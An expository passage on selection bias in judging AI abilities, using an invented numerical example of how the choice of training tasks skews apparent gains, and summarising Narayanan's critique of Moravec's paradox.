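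In an invented example with eight tasks, a model without special training scores 50% on each of the four tractable tasks and 20% on each of the four difficult ones. Special training adds ten points to the model's score on any task. The developer has the resources to train for four of the eight.

| What the developer trains for | Average of trained tasks | Average of other tasks | Apparent effect of training |
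|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tractable, 1 difficult | 52.5% | 27.5% | +25 points |
| 2 of each | 45% | 35% | +10 points |
| 1 tractable, 3 difficult | 37.5% | 42.5% | −5 points |

In the first row, training appears to add 25 points, but 15 of these come from the choice of tasks. An observer who knew which tasks were tractable could compare trained and untrained tasks within each group, and would find the correct effect, ten points, in every row.

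The last row shows the opposite bias. If a developer concentrates on its model's weaknesses, its effort will seem to have no effect, or even to do harm.

The example assumes that training adds the same amount everywhere, but it might add 20 points to a tractable task and none to a difficult one. There would then be no single way to divide the credit for a strength between effort and the task, just as there is no single way to divide a rectangle's area between its width and its height. It is more useful to ask how performance on each kind of task changes when a developer trains for it. A laboratory could find out by collecting many tasks, choosing half of them at random for training so that effort doesn't depend on tractability, and comparing the two halves.

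Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as intelligence tests, are comparatively easy for computers, while things a one-year-old can do, such as seeing and moving about, are hard for them. People often cite it as a rule about which tasks are difficult for AI. Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it on a proper sample of tasks, and that it mainly reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting.

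He divides tasks into four groups. Some are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers give little attention to either group, because the first is trivial and they can make almost no progress on the second. They concentrate on tasks that are easy only for people, such as playing football, or easy only for computers, such as searching the web.

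If each of the four groups contained 100 tasks, how hard a task is for people would not predict how hard it is for computers. But once the two groups that researchers find uninteresting are ignored, every remaining task is either easy for people and hard for computers, or hard for people and easy for computers. The paradox would then appear only because of which tasks were selected.

Narayanan supports this with examples rather than a count, so he hasn't shown that the paradox is false. But his criticism applies equally to evidence that AI abilities are uneven. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to be easy for people and hard for models, and journalists prefer stories about a model that solves research problems but can't read a clock. A collection of such cases will make models look more uneven than a random sample of tasks would.

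Narayanan also warns against treating a task's present difficulty as permanent. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. He notes that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, but the method needed graphics processors, which they began to use for AI only much later. So for about two decades, object recognition could look intrinsically hard even though researchers already had most of the method that would solve it.
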